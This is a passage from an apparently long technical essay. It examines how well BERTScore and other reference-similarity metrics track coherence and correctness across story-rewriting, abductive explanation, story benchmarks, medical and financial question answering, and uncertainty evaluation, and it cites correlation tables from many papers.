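| GPT-2 without further training | 1.62 | 2.05 | 1.51 | 60.17 |
| GPT-2 trained on similar stories | 1.79 | 2.07 | 4.09 | 62.23 |
| GPT-2 trained on stories and changed sentences | 1.65 | 1.95 | 4.00 | 64.31 |
| GPT-2 trained to restore original endings | 2.60 | 1.66 | 76.57 | 64.15 |
| GPT-2 trained on human rewritings | 2.62 | 1.82 | 76.63 | 64.06 |
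| People | 2.55 | 2.52 | 65.12 | 63.58 |

People's endings fit the changed fact far better than those of the model trained on their rewritings (2.52 against 1.82), but had a lower BERTScore (63.58 against 64.06). The two models whose endings best fit the changed fact had the two lowest BERTScores.

One ending by the model trained on human rewritings stays close to the original but doesn't make much sense. In the original story, Rob trips over another player in a soccer game, apologises, and goes on to play the best game of his life. The new second sentence says that he took up the guitar after middle school. In the model's ending, he trips over the guitar during the song, apologises to the other person, and plays "the best song of his life". The model replaced the soccer words with musical ones but kept the plot.

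Qin and colleagues then compared the metrics with human ratings of 800 single endings, 300 by people and 500 by the five models.

| Metric | Correlation with "plot kept" | Correlation with "changed fact respected" |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.68 | −0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | −0.14 |
| BERTScore | 0.19 | 0.11 |

BLEU and ROUGE-L measure the first quality fairly well. They measure the second poorly because the easiest way to get a high overlap is to leave the ending unchanged, which ignores the new fact. Choosing a program by its BLEU score would therefore tend to favor one that respects the change less well.

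BERTScore correlates with the ratings in the right direction, but Qin and colleagues call the correlation weak and note that the metric hardly distinguishes the models. Squaring the correlation of 0.11 gives a *shared variance* of about 1%, which is the share of the variation in the ratings that a straight-line prediction from the scores would account for. Noise in the ratings may be part of the reason, since the crowdworkers agreed only moderately with each other and noisy ratings lower every correlation. But a standard correction for that noise would raise 0.11 only to about 0.14.

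### How a weak correlation became a licence

A year later, *Back to the Future* (Qin, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020) presented DELOREAN, a method that repeatedly revises a language model's draft so that it follows from the text before it and stays close to the original ending. The paper reported BERTScore because it "was shown to best correlate with human judges' notion of counterfactual coherence". BERTScore did do best of the metrics tested in 2019, but readers could easily take this statement to mean that it measures coherence well. The paper later reports that DELOREAN has the highest BERTScore "for counterfactual coherence".

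DELOREAN scored 63.36 and people scored 61.87. When raters compared the two for coherence, they preferred the human ending in 61% of cases, DELOREAN's in 10%, and neither in the rest.

Two of the simpler methods also had BERTScores that did not match their coherence ratings. One had GPT-2 continue the story freely several times and kept the continuation that a second model scored as most coherent. Raters gave its endings the highest average coherence of any program, 1.80 against 1.66 for DELOREAN, but the method's BERTScore of 60.07 was the second lowest in the comparison. The other method, a version of GPT-2 trained to restore original endings, had a BERTScore of 62.49 but a coherence rating of only 1.23. It copied the original ending word for word in 84% of cases.

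*Back to the Future* reports all these human ratings, so its conclusions about DELOREAN don't depend on BERTScore. The risk is that later papers will adopt the metric without using human raters.

### A classifier that reads the context

*Unsupervised Editing for Counterfactual Stories* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2021) proposed EDUCAT, a rewriting method that looks for words that conflict with the new fact, then replaces, inserts or deletes one word at a time. The paper also introduced EntScore, a metric that takes the context into account, to evaluate EDUCAT.

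EntScore is a RoBERTa classifier that receives the opening of a story and an ending, without any reference. Chen and colleagues trained it on TimeTravel, using four examples from each rewritten story. They labelled the original opening with the original ending and the new opening with the new ending as entailment, and the two crossed combinations as contradiction. Every ending appears once with each label, so the classifier has to compare it with the opening and can't succeed by recognising endings that sound odd by themselves. The score is the probability it assigns to entailment.

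Chen and colleagues then compared several metrics with human ratings of how coherent the generated endings were.

| Metric | Correlation with coherence ratings | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.26 | 7% |
| BERTScore | 0.33 | 11% |
| EntScore, smaller classifier | 0.39 | 15% |
| EntScore, larger classifier | 0.47 | 22% |

EntScore accounts for about twice as much of the variation as BERTScore. But it was trained on the same kind of stories, with openings changed in the same way, so the result doesn't show how well a general entailment classifier would do.

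EntScore's larger classifier also wrongly ranked DELOREAN above EDUCAT. It gave DELOREAN's endings an average of 51.40 and EDUCAT's 32.28, but raters preferred EDUCAT's endings for coherence in 45% of comparisons and DELOREAN's in 23%. Chen and colleagues suspect that EntScore depends mainly on the changed sentence and too little on the rest of the story. They add that human readers are good at inventing a link between two events, so one small edit can make an ending acceptable to them.

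BERTScore's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.11 in 2019 to 0.33 in 2021, on stories from the same data set. Several differences between the studies may have contributed. The 2019 raters were crowdworkers who judged only whether an ending respected the changed fact, while the 2021 raters were graduate students who had a training session and judged whether the ending was coherent with the whole opening. The 2019 sample included 300 endings written by people, while the 2021 sample contained only generated endings. BLEU's correlation also rose, from −0.18 to 0.26, which suggests that much of the change came from the endings or the question raters were asked, rather than from BERTScore.

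But the BERTScores themselves don't agree either. The table compares results for the medium-sized GPT-2 and for people in all three papers.

| Author of the ending | Qin and colleagues: BLEU / BERTScore | *Back to the Future*: BLEU / BERTScore | Chen and colleagues: BLEU / BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 trained on similar stories | 4.09 / 62.23 | 4.06 / 62.55 | 3.90 / 53.00 |
| GPT-2 trained to restore original endings | 76.57 / 64.15 | 75.92 / 62.49 | 76.37 / 80.20 |
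| GPT-2 trained on human rewritings | 76.63 / 64.06 | 75.71 / 62.39 | 76.35 / 81.72 |
| People | 65.12 / 63.58 | 64.93 / 61.87 | 64.76 / 78.82 |

The BLEU scores are nearly identical, so the three papers probably evaluated much the same texts. In the first two, BERTScore barely separates endings that share most of the reference's word sequences from endings that share almost none. In the third, the difference is about 27 points, much closer to what one would expect from the formula. The researchers must have used different encoders, references or other settings, or one of the calculations contains an error. Rescaling can't explain the discrepancy, because it preserves order, and the first two rows are in opposite orders in the second and third papers.

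The BERTScores in *Back to the Future* are almost the same as those Qin and colleagues had reported for a second version of the metric, whose encoder they had trained further on stories. That version had a correlation of 0.10 with respect for the changed fact. There may therefore be three versions of "BERTScore" in this line of work, and a correlation found for one doesn't necessarily hold for another. Even so, in each paper people's endings score lower than those of the model trained on human rewritings.

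### Changing a fact that the story never states

TimeTravel changes a sentence in the story, while *PASTA* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2022) changes a fact that the reader has to infer. For example, if a soda spills in a story, a reader may infer that its lid was loose. The program then has to revise the story so that readers would infer that the lid was tight, without stating it directly. It may need to edit any of the story's five sentences.

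Ghosh and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on comparison with a reference here. A valid revision may differ from the reference. The original and revised stories share about 90% of their words, so almost any output gets a high score. And changing a few words can make the story illogical while hardly affecting the score. They therefore asked crowdworkers whether each revised story was logical and whether the new fact could be inferred from it, and counted the story as acceptable only if both were true.

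| Model | BERTScore | Acceptable revisions |
|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 82.1 | 54.0% |
| T5-base | 81.6 | 34.0% |
| GPT-3 | 80.7 | 48.5% |

BERTScore ranked the best model first but put T5-base ahead of GPT-3, although GPT-3 produced acceptable revisions far more often. Ghosh and colleagues trained both T5 models on human revisions but showed GPT-3 only ten examples. The T5 models may therefore have imitated the style of the reference revisions more closely without reasoning better.

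For single revisions, BERTScore's correlation with human judgements of validity was 0.21, compared with 0.14 for GLEU, a relative of BLEU, and 0.13 for ROUGE. In a second task, where the model had to name the unstated facts that explain the difference between two versions of a story, BERTScore reached 0.27. It was the best automatic metric in both tasks, sharing 4% of its variance with human judgements in the first and 7% in the second. These figures measure how well the score predicts whether an output is valid, not whether a more plausible story scores higher than a less plausible one.

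Ghosh and colleagues strongly recommend human evaluation and would use BERTScore only where human evaluation is too expensive. They used BERTScore themselves to choose how to prompt GPT-3. On 200 revisions per setting, the best combination scored 83.3 and the worst 81.2. Because BERTScore is so weakly linked to validity, a two-point difference gives little reason to expect the chosen prompt to produce more acceptable stories.

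### Explaining what happened in between

In another task, called *abductive* generation, the program receives the beginning and end of a story and has to explain what happened in between. Abduction is inference to the most plausible explanation. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced ART, a data set for this task with about 20,000 pairs of beginnings and endings and more than 200,000 proposed explanations.

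In one of their examples, Carl goes to a shop desperate to find flour tortillas for a recipe, and later he leaves very frustrated. A rude cashier would explain his frustration, but given why he went, it is more likely that the shop had corn tortillas but no flour ones. A good explanation has to fit both observations, and BERTScore takes neither as input.

Crowdworkers wrote the implausible explanations in ART by changing up to five words of a plausible one. Many bad answers in the data set are therefore near-copies of good ones, and similarity metrics are most likely to overrate this kind of text. Telling plausible from implausible explanations is also different from telling entailment from contradiction. A type of model that scored 88.9% on ordinary natural language inference chose the more plausible of two explanations only 58.8% of the time, compared with 91.4% for people and 50% for guessing.

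BERTScore did better on generated explanations than on rewritten endings. *Back to the Future* reports the scores and human ratings, from 0 to 1, of how well each explanation fitted the two observations. The programs in the table are all versions of GPT-2. "Reranked" means that a second model picked the most coherent of 20 attempts, and COMET is a model that supplies commonsense inferences.

| Author of the explanation | BERTScore | Fit with both observations |
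|---|---|---|
| People | 53.30 | 0.783 |
| GPT-2 trained on ART, with COMET | 49.71 | 0.286 |
| GPT-2 trained on ART | 49.38 | 0.314 |
| DELOREAN | 42.86 | 0.297 |
| GPT-2 given both observations, reranked | 41.93 | 0.236 |
| GPT-2 given the first observation, reranked | 41.58 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 given both observations | 40.03 | 0.108 |

People rank first on both measures, and the three weakest programs rank in the same order on both. This supports premise 4. Even when many explanations are possible, better ones are on average somewhat closer to what people wrote.

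One likely reason is that this task provides no original ending to copy. A program that rewrites a TimeTravel story can get close to the reference by mostly copying the original ending and ignoring the new fact, but in this task it has to come up with roughly the right event.

The size of the differences in BERTScore is misleading, though. DELOREAN's explanations fitted about as well as those of the models trained on ART, but their BERTScore was more than six points lower. Training on ART probably teaches a model the length and style of the references as well as their content. People's explanations fitted more than twice as well as the trained models' explanations, but their BERTScore was only about four points higher. Bhagavatula and colleagues found much the same with a simpler question. Raters accepted 96% of human explanations and 38% to 45% of those by three trained models, while BERTScore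 was 53.30 for people and 48.46 to 48.74 for the models.

### Training programs to match the reference

In *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, Liu, Muston and colleagues (2026) used TimeTravel to train three language models of seven or eight billion parameters in different ways, including with closeness to the reference as the goal. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then rated each ending from 1 to 3 on how free it was of contradictions within the story. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with ROUGE-L computed against the closest of three human endings.

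| Training | ROUGE-L | Logic rating |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.502 | 2.735 |
| Imitating human rewritings | 0.835 | 2.320 |
| Reward for high ROUGE-L | 0.863 | 2.007 |
| Reward for narrative structure | 0.299 | 2.785 |
| Human endings | – | 2.884 |

The more closely the model's endings matched the references, the less logical they were. The other two models showed the same contrast between imitation and the reward for narrative structure. For that reward, another language model counted the stages of a complete plot in each ending, such as a disruption and an attempt to deal with it.

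One test story shows why the logic ratings were low. Kimmy is on her way to Paris with her class, and the new second sentence says that her plane crashed into the ocean and killed everyone. The model that had learnt to imitate human rewritings repeated the original ending, in which the students "couldn't wait to start seeing museums and churches" and went shopping. The human rewriter also mentioned the museums and churches, but wrote that Kimmy had wanted to see them and that her parents planned her funeral. The model with the narrative reward wrote about the wreckage at the bottom of the ocean. Its ending fits the crash, but shares only Kimmy's name and common words such as *the* and *was* with the human reference.

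These experiments used ROUGE-L and BLEU, and BERTScore might have followed the logic ratings a little better. The judge is also imperfect. Its logic ratings had a correlation of 0.34 with the median of three human annotators, whose agreement with one another was even lower, at 0.24 on average. The annotators disagreed about a story in which Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, and looks around the shop for something else he could afford. One called this impossible because he has no money, while another assumed he was still carrying his usual pocket money. Readers fill such gaps differently, which limits how well any metric can agree with them.

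In a blind comparison of 50 pairs of endings, another annotator preferred the model with the narrative reward to the imitating model 72% of the time, but all the annotators were among the paper's authors.

Girard and Piccardi similarly say that when only a few words need to change, a metric based on overall similarity may give too much weight to the text that stays the same. The outputs of the programs they trained in the ordinary way had a ROUGE-L of 60.9 with the reference, and the published figures imply 76.5 with the original ending. The outputs were therefore closer to the ending the programs were supposed to change than to the reference.

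Their remedy is to subtract one similarity from the other. If M is any similarity metric,

Δ = M(candidate, reference) − M(candidate, original ending)

Suppose the original ending and the reference have a similarity of 0.7. A copy of the original then gets 0.7 − 1, or −0.3. A sound ending in new words, with a similarity of 0.4 to both, gets 0, so it ranks above the copy. But irrelevant text with a similarity of 0.1 to both also gets 0. Girard and Piccardi therefore add the similarity to the reference, which gives 0.4 for the copy, 0.4 for the sound ending and 0.1 for the irrelevant text. This correctly ranks the irrelevant text last, but the copy ties with the sound ending. That is still better than plain similarity, which gives the copy 0.7 and the sound ending 0.4. The combined score works only where an original ending exists, and like the metrics it builds on, it doesn't use the changed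 sentence.

### What more references can and cannot repair

Collecting more references is the obvious response to the one-to-many problem. Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers for four more replies at each of 6,740 points in everyday conversations. In a sample, raters considered 92% of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the original ones. The researchers then scored each candidate by its similarity to the closest reference, as BERTScore does.

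All eleven metrics correlated better with human ratings of 500 replies when more references were used. The metric most like BERTScore also matches each word with its nearest counterpart, but uses fixed word vectors. Its correlation with the ratings rose from 0.12 with one reference to 0.24 with five. Even with five references, it explained only about 6% of the variance in the ratings, up from about 1%.

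The quality of the references matters as well as their number. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *REAM#*, took 500 queries from Chinese social websites and had annotators rate 14 generated replies to each. As they added up to ten good references per query, BERTScore's correlation with the ratings increased. When they replaced the last five with replies to other queries, the correlation fell. A dull reference such as *I don't know* also does harm, because a program that always gives that answer gets a perfect score.

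Because the metric keeps the highest similarity, an extra reference can raise a candidate's score but never lower it. More references can therefore raise the low score of a sound ending, if one of them is similar to it, but they can't fix the high score of an unsound ending that closely matches a reference already in the set. They may still improve the ranking if enough sound endings come to score higher than the unsound one.

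In TimeTravel, even this is difficult, because all the references for a story are light edits of the same original ending, so a program that copies the original is close to all of them. Chen and colleagues scored each ending against three human rewritings and used a fourth to represent human performance. The version of GPT-2 that mostly copied the original still had a higher BERTScore than the human endings, 80.20 against 78.82. On EntScore, which compares an ending with the changed opening, it scored 18.00 and the human endings scored 80.56.

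## What agreement with human ratings does and does not show

Someone could accept all these weaknesses and still defend similarity metrics because their scores correlate with human ratings. According to Premise 5, BERTScore's agreement with human raters on translation is evidence that it also works for other tasks and other qualities of text.

### How researchers validate a metric

To validate a metric, researchers have several systems produce outputs for the same inputs and ask people to rate them. They then score the same outputs with the metric and calculate how well the two sets of numbers agree. Many use Pearson's correlation coefficient:

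r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here *x* is the metric's score for an output, *y* is the output's human rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The result is 1 if all the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relationship, and −1 if they lie on a falling line.

Each point in a *segment-level* correlation is one output, while each point in a *system-level* correlation is one system, with its scores and ratings averaged over all its outputs. System-level correlations are usually much higher because averaging cancels out chance differences between outputs. If chance differences in wording shift BERTScore by about 0.03 between outputs, they shift an average over 900 outputs by only about 0.001. A metric with a high system-level correlation can therefore help decide which system is better, but the correlation doesn't show that the metric can identify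 a faulty output.

A metric's correlation with human ratings also depends on what the raters were asked to judge. In WMT18, they judged how well a translation expressed the meaning of a reference, not whether the text contradicted itself. In *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers validate metrics. They found no settled practice, and they found that correlations varied with the task and data set, including for LLM judges.

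### A perfect correlation that one system can undo

Suppose researchers test three story-writing systems, A, B and C, and people check what share of each system's stories are free of contradictions. The researchers later add a fourth system, D, whose stories stay on topic and imitate the style of the references but often contradict themselves.

| System | Mean BERTScore | Consistent stories |
|---|---|---|
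| A | 0.84 | 40% |
| B | 0.86 | 60% |
| C | 0.88 | 80% |
| D | 0.89 | 30% |

For A, B and C, the correlation is exactly 1. BERTScore might achieve this without responding to contradictions at all, if C is a better model that both writes more like people and makes fewer mistakes. Adding D lowers the correlation to about 0.08, because D is the least consistent system but has the highest score. The original correlation depended on closeness to the reference and consistency improving together, and D improves only closeness to the reference.

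Even without D, the score may be useless for judging individual stories. Suppose B wrote 100 stories, 60 of them consistent, and the consistent and inconsistent stories have the same average BERTScore, 0.86, and the same spread. The scores then don't help a reader tell which of B's stories contradict themselves.

Pooling the stories can hide this. Suppose A and C also wrote 100 stories each, and within every system the scores have a standard deviation of 0.02 and no relationship with consistency. Across all 300 stories, the segment-level correlation is still about 0.21, entirely because of differences between systems: a story with a high score is more likely to be by C. So even a segment-level correlation doesn't show that a metric can separate good outputs from bad ones by the same system, unless researchers calculate it for each system separately.

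### Two benchmarks of story metrics

*OpenMEVA* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used 2,000 stories written by five models that are now long out of date. Half were five-sentence stories about everyday life based on the ROCStories collection, and half were longer stories based on WritingPrompts, a collection of story ideas and the stories people wrote in response. Five paid workers rated each story's overall quality from 1 to 5, taking off points for repetition, unrelated events, conflicting logic and chaotic scenes.

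Guan and colleagues also tested the metrics on individual types of error. They compared stories rated above 4 with stories in which at least three of the five workers had found the same single type. The table shows BERTScore's correlations.

| Human judgement | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.127 | 0.033 |
| Good story or conflicting logic | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| Good story or chaotic scenes | 0.228 | 0.063 |

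The correlations for conflicting logic are rough estimates, because they are based on only 85 stories in one collection and 118 in the other, but they are close to zero in both. BERTScore detected chaotic scenes somewhat better, at least in the short stories. Noisy ratings are unlikely to explain the low correlations with overall quality, because the workers agreed fairly well with each other.

Guan and colleagues also compared groups of 200 stories. When one group had a slightly higher average BERTScore than another, people often rated it significantly lower. A small gain in BERTScore is therefore poor evidence that a new model writes better stories.

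The same benchmark shows how much pooling stories from different models can raise a metric's correlation with human ratings. UNION, a metric trained to distinguish human-written stories from damaged ones, had a correlation of 0.41 across all the short stories, but between 0.10 and 0.32 within the output of a single model. For the longer stories, it was 0.33 overall and between 0.02 and 0.15 within a model. Some decline is normal because quality varies less within one model's output. Guan and colleagues didn't report this comparison for BERTScore, whose overall correlation was already low.

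Chhun, Colombo and colleagues (2022) found much higher correlations in *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics*. Their data set, HANNA, contains stories written by ten systems and by people for 96 prompts, also from WritingPrompts. Three workers rated each story on six criteria, including coherence, defined as "how much the story makes sense". Chhun and colleagues then compared the ratings of the generated stories with scores from 72 automatic metrics.

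For single stories, BERTScore's recall had a correlation of 0.37 with human ratings of coherence. Chhun and colleagues calculated this correlation across the ten systems' stories for each prompt, then averaged over the prompts, so the figure still includes differences between systems. For system averages, BERTScore's F1 had a correlation of 0.88 with coherence, one of the best results of any metric.

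These results are the strongest evidence for using BERTScore to compare the coherence of story-writing systems. But the systems' average scores correlated at least as well with ratings of other qualities: 0.89 with empathy and, for BERTScore recall, 0.91 with surprise and 0.96 with complexity. A score that specifically measured coherence should correlate best with coherence ratings. This suggests that BERTScore mainly separates generally better systems from generally worse ones, as in the example with A, B and C.

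The choice of systems probably affects the correlation with human ratings too. On the five-point scale, nine of the ten systems averaged between 2.86 and 3.31 for coherence, while the tenth, HINT, averaged 2.38. A metric that gives HINT a low score gets much of its correlation from that one system. Chhun and colleagues found that for most criteria, including coherence, removing a few systems made the correlations considerably worse.

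For single stories, the correlation of 0.37 may understate how well BERTScore tracks coherence, because the coherence ratings were unreliable. The average of three workers' ratings had an estimated reliability of 0.29 (plausible range 0.10 to 0.48), where 1 is perfectly reliable. Even if the reliability were 0.48, the standard correction for noise would raise the correlation to about 0.53. But a simple measure of repeated word sequences, which uses neither a reference nor embeddings, did slightly better than BERTScore, with a correlation of 0.38, so much of what raters disliked may have been repetition.

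For stories based on the same collection of prompts, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.03 in one benchmark and 0.37 in the other. The benchmarks differed in their systems, rating questions, variants of BERTScore and methods of calculation. A claim that BERTScore correlates with human judgement means little without these details.

### What later story studies found

Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel (2024), in *Do Language Models Enjoy Their Own Stories?*, had language models rate the HANNA stories. The study measured agreement with human ratings using Kendall's coefficient, which usually gives lower values than Pearson's, and averaged it over the six criteria. For system averages, the coefficient was 0.57 for BERTScore, 0.70 for the best language model and 0.73 for individual human raters. The human figure is somewhat too high because each person's ratings were part of the average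 they were compared with.

For single stories, the best language model's correlation with human ratings was only 0.25, and no other automatic metric exceeded 0.18. Chhun, Suchanek and Clavel conclude that language models are useful for comparing systems but unreliable for evaluating a single story. They also stopped calculating correlations separately for each prompt, reasoning that stories from the same prompt, unlike translations of the same sentence, don't have to resemble each other.

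Later work gives little reason to change this conclusion. *What Matters in Evaluating Book-Length Stories?* (2025) reports that BERTScore and BARTScore still align poorly with human standards for stories. It adds that metrics trained specifically for stories had been tested only on short ones from ROCStories and WritingPrompts. According to the survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), language models usually agree with people better than BLEU or BERTScore does, but their agreement is still only low to moderate.

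*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) correlates automatic metrics with human ratings separately for stories by people and stories by language models. For the language models' stories, only one metric, SBERT-Div, had a correlation stronger than 0.2, whether positive or negative. Its correlations with authenticity, effectiveness, elaboration and fluency were negative. The ratings concern creativity rather than consistency, but the result is what one would expect if much of a metric's apparent success comes from differences between groups of writers.

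BERTScore and LLM judges can also disagree when the task specifies much of the story. *What Comes Next?* (Hyeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 systems that continue children's picture books. Each system received the current page and a description of the next one, including the characters, their actions and the scene. Three LLM judges rated the text from systems built on large models highly, but those systems led weaker ones by less on BERTScore.

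Hyeon and colleagues suspect that length explains the difference. The original pages averaged 107 characters, while the large models wrote more than 200, often adding unnecessary details or explanations. They consider this a real fault in a children's book. If they are right, BERTScore penalised a fault that the judges missed, but one of style that has little to do with whether the story is consistent.

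### A correlation of 0.86 with an LLM judge

The strongest recent evidence for similarity metrics comes from finance. In *FinReasoning*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 language models on Chinese financial texts. In one part of the test, a model must locate, explain and correct one to three errors of terminology, fact or logic inserted into a long text. BERTScore and SimCSE measure how close the model's explanation and correction are to reference versions. Two language models also grade the explanation and correction for correctness, reasoning, relevance and completeness, and Zhu and colleagues combine these grades into one judge score.

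BERTScore had a correlation of 0.86 with the judge's score, and SimCSE had 0.91. These correlations are far higher than those for single stories, which is to be expected for two reasons. A correction has to restore a particular text, so the reference determines much more of the answer than it does in a story. The 19 models also differ widely in ability, with average scores from 11.8 to 67.2 out of 100 on this part of the test, so almost any sensible measure could separate the best from the worst.

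The correlations compare the similarity metrics with an automatic judge, though, so they don't directly show that the metrics agree with people. Zhu and colleagues present them as evidence that the judge is reliable. The average scores for each type of error also give a very different impression than the correlations do.

| Type of error | Explanation: BERTScore | Explanation: judge | Correction: BERTScore | Correction: judge |
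|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 66.0 | 49.9 | 36.7 | 50.4 |
| Fact | 64.8 | 57.7 | 52.8 | 58.5 |
| Logic | 61.9 | 62.8 | 26.4 | 62.2 |

BERTScore ranks corrections of logical errors last by a wide margin, while the judge ranks them first. For explanations, the two orders are exactly opposite. SimCSE's scores for corrections are within about 1.3 points of BERTScore's, so a different similarity metric doesn't resolve the conflict. A metric can evidently agree with a judge about which models are better but disagree about which tasks they do well.

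A likely reason is that there are more ways to repair an argument than to restore a fact. If someone changes a company's revenue from 40 million to 60 million, the correction has to contain the original figure. If a conclusion no longer follows from the evidence, an editor can change the conclusion, add a missing step or qualify the claim, so a sound repair may look quite unlike the reference. Premise 4 therefore fails in this task, even though the overall correlation looks excellent.

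The choice of metric also affects the paper's conclusions. Zhu and colleagues report that models explain errors better than they correct them, by 20.2 points for terminology, 9.7 for facts and 24.3 for logic, based on the average of BERTScore, SimCSE and the judge's score. On the judge's score alone, corrections do slightly better than explanations for terminology (by 0.5 points) and facts (by 0.8), and slightly worse for logic (by 0.6). The reported gap therefore comes almost entirely from the similarity metrics, which may be lower for corrections simply because corrections and explanations are different kinds of text.

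The judge may give too high a grade to a correction that only sounds plausible, or a good explanation may influence its grade for the correction. Zhu and colleagues chose the weights of the two language models to match expert annotations as closely as possible, but this doesn't rule out either problem. To settle this, experts would have to check a sample of logical corrections with low BERTScores and high grades.

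### Doctors' answers and GPT-4o's

*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) compares metrics with medical experts' ratings of answers to patients' questions. The questions in DermaVQA and WoundcareVQA come with photographs of skin conditions and wounds, while LiveQA and MedDialog contain only text. The table compares BERTScore with three LLM judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

| Data set | Quality rated | BERTScore | LLM judges |
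|---|---|---|---|
| DermaVQA, English | Overall | 0.33 | 0.34–0.42 |
| LiveQA, English | Overall | 0.39 | 0.36–0.40 |
| WoundcareVQA, English | Overall | 0.25 | 0.38–0.43 |
| DermaVQA, Chinese | Factual consistency | 0.41 | 0.39–0.40 |
| MedDialog, Chinese | Factual consistency | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| WoundcareVQA, Chinese | Factual consistency | 0.13 | 0.33–0.41 |

BERTScore did as well as the judges on LiveQA, and slightly or clearly better on two of the Chinese sets. Yim and colleagues suspect that the shorter Chinese answers helped. But "factual consistency" here meant agreement with the doctors' reference answers, which, by premise 1, is close to what BERTScore should measure. Even so, BERTScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.41 for skin conditions and 0.13 for wounds, although the language and rating question were the same.

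Metrics with similar correlations can also differ in how well they work in practice. On LiveQA, BERTScore and GPT-4o both had a correlation of 0.39. When Yim and colleagues checked how often each metric correctly identified the better of two answers, or recognised a tie, BERTScore was right 29% of the time and GPT-4o 65%. They counted BERTScore differences below 0.05 as ties. A smaller threshold might have improved BERTScore's result, but users have to choose a threshold, and the correlation doesn't show which one to use.

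In another experiment, Yim and colleagues scored one doctor's answer to each wound question against two other doctors' answers. They then compared these scores with GPT-4o's, which were based on all three doctors' answers.

| Language and author | BERTScore | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| English, doctors | 0.663 | 0.975 |
| English, GPT-4o | 0.664 | 0.863 |
| Chinese, doctors | 0.690 | 0.975 |
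| Chinese, GPT-4o | 0.692 | 0.661 |

The experts preferred the doctors' answers, by a wide margin in Chinese, but the BERTScores were practically equal. The extra reference probably gave GPT-4o a small advantage. Without it, the doctors might have come out slightly ahead, but not by enough to match the difference in the experts' ratings. GPT-4o as a judge did worse than BERTScore here, because it rated its own answers clearly higher than the doctors' in both languages.

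### When the score decides which answers are correct

Researchers also use similarity scores to test other methods, and an error in the scores can change a study's result. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for methods that estimate how likely a model's answer is to be wrong. A good method gives wrong answers higher uncertainty than correct ones. Testing this requires knowing which answers are correct, and many researchers count an answer as correct if its similarity to a reference answer is above a threshold.

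Santilli and colleagues evaluated eight uncertainty methods with four language models on four question-answering data sets. They varied only how they judged whether an answer was correct, and the ranking of the methods changed. They therefore had four people label 450 answers and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Way of deciding correctness | Kappa with human labels |
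|---|---|
| BERTScore of at least 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity of at least 0.9 | 0 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity of at least 0.4 | 0.47–0.50 |
| AlignScore of at least 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 |
| LLM judge | 0.80–0.85 |

The LLM judge and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text agrees with another, agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. BERTScore's agreement with the raters was little better than chance. The choice of threshold explains part of this gap, as the two results for sentence embeddings show, but Santilli and colleagues found that the best threshold for such metrics varied between data sets and with the length of the answers.

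Length explains why the rankings changed. The references were short, so a correct answer in a full sentence scored lower than the same answer in two words. BERTScore had a rank correlation of −0.7 with the number of tokens in the answer, compared with about zero for the LLM judge. Some uncertainty methods also depend on length. One multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and since each probability is below 1, longer answers get a lower product and count as more uncertain.

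If a similarity score and an error-detection method both depend on answer length, the method can look much better than it is. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of the short answers and half of the long ones are correct, but the similarity score labels all the short ones correct and all the long ones wrong. Counting words would then appear to detect errors perfectly, with an AUC of 1, although its true AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. Santilli and colleagues found a milder form of this effect. Counting tokens or characters was competitive with uncertainty methods when BERTScore or a similar metric was used to determine correctness, but came last when an LLM judged it.

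They also proved that such errors don't average out. If a score's mistakes are unrelated to the methods under test, they make all the methods look closer to guessing but don't give any method an advantage. If the mistakes are related to something a method also responds to, they bias the comparison for or against that method, no matter how many answers the researchers collect.

### Similarity as a training target

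The most demanding use of a metric is as a reward, where a model learns to produce outputs that score higher. The metric must then distinguish better from worse outputs of the same model, so a high system-level correlation is little help. Training also changes the outputs, so a correlation between closeness to the reference and quality may hold for texts that nobody has optimised for closeness but break down once a model learns to raise its score in ways other than improving quality. Even without training, a developer who chose the highest-scoring of the four systems in the example would choose D.

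*Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) rewards a model's open-ended answers based on their BERTScore against a reference answer. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues against such rewards for text-based world models, which predict what an agent will observe after it acts. BERTScore compares the predicted and actual descriptions without accounting for the action. For example, if the actual description includes *the door is locked*, a prediction with *the door is unlocked* would be very similar but could lead the agent to act differently.

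*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tests such a reward on a model that reconstructs a text from another model's internal representation of it. The researchers generated many candidate reconstructions and trained the model to prefer the candidate in each pair with the higher BERTScore. After about 18,000 pairs, the model's average BERTScore had hardly changed, and its reconstructions preserved the gist and details of the source slightly less well. When the researchers instead chose the preferred candidate by an LLM judge's score for either gist or detail, both gist and detail improved substantially, while BERTScore fell.

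The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because the final test measured the same qualities that the judge had rewarded. But training for gist also improved detail, and training for detail improved gist, so the model hadn't merely learnt to satisfy one scoring rule. When BERTScore was the reward, BERTScore itself didn't rise, so the model wasn't gaming the metric. Choosing candidates by BERTScore apparently gave the model little useful information about what to improve.

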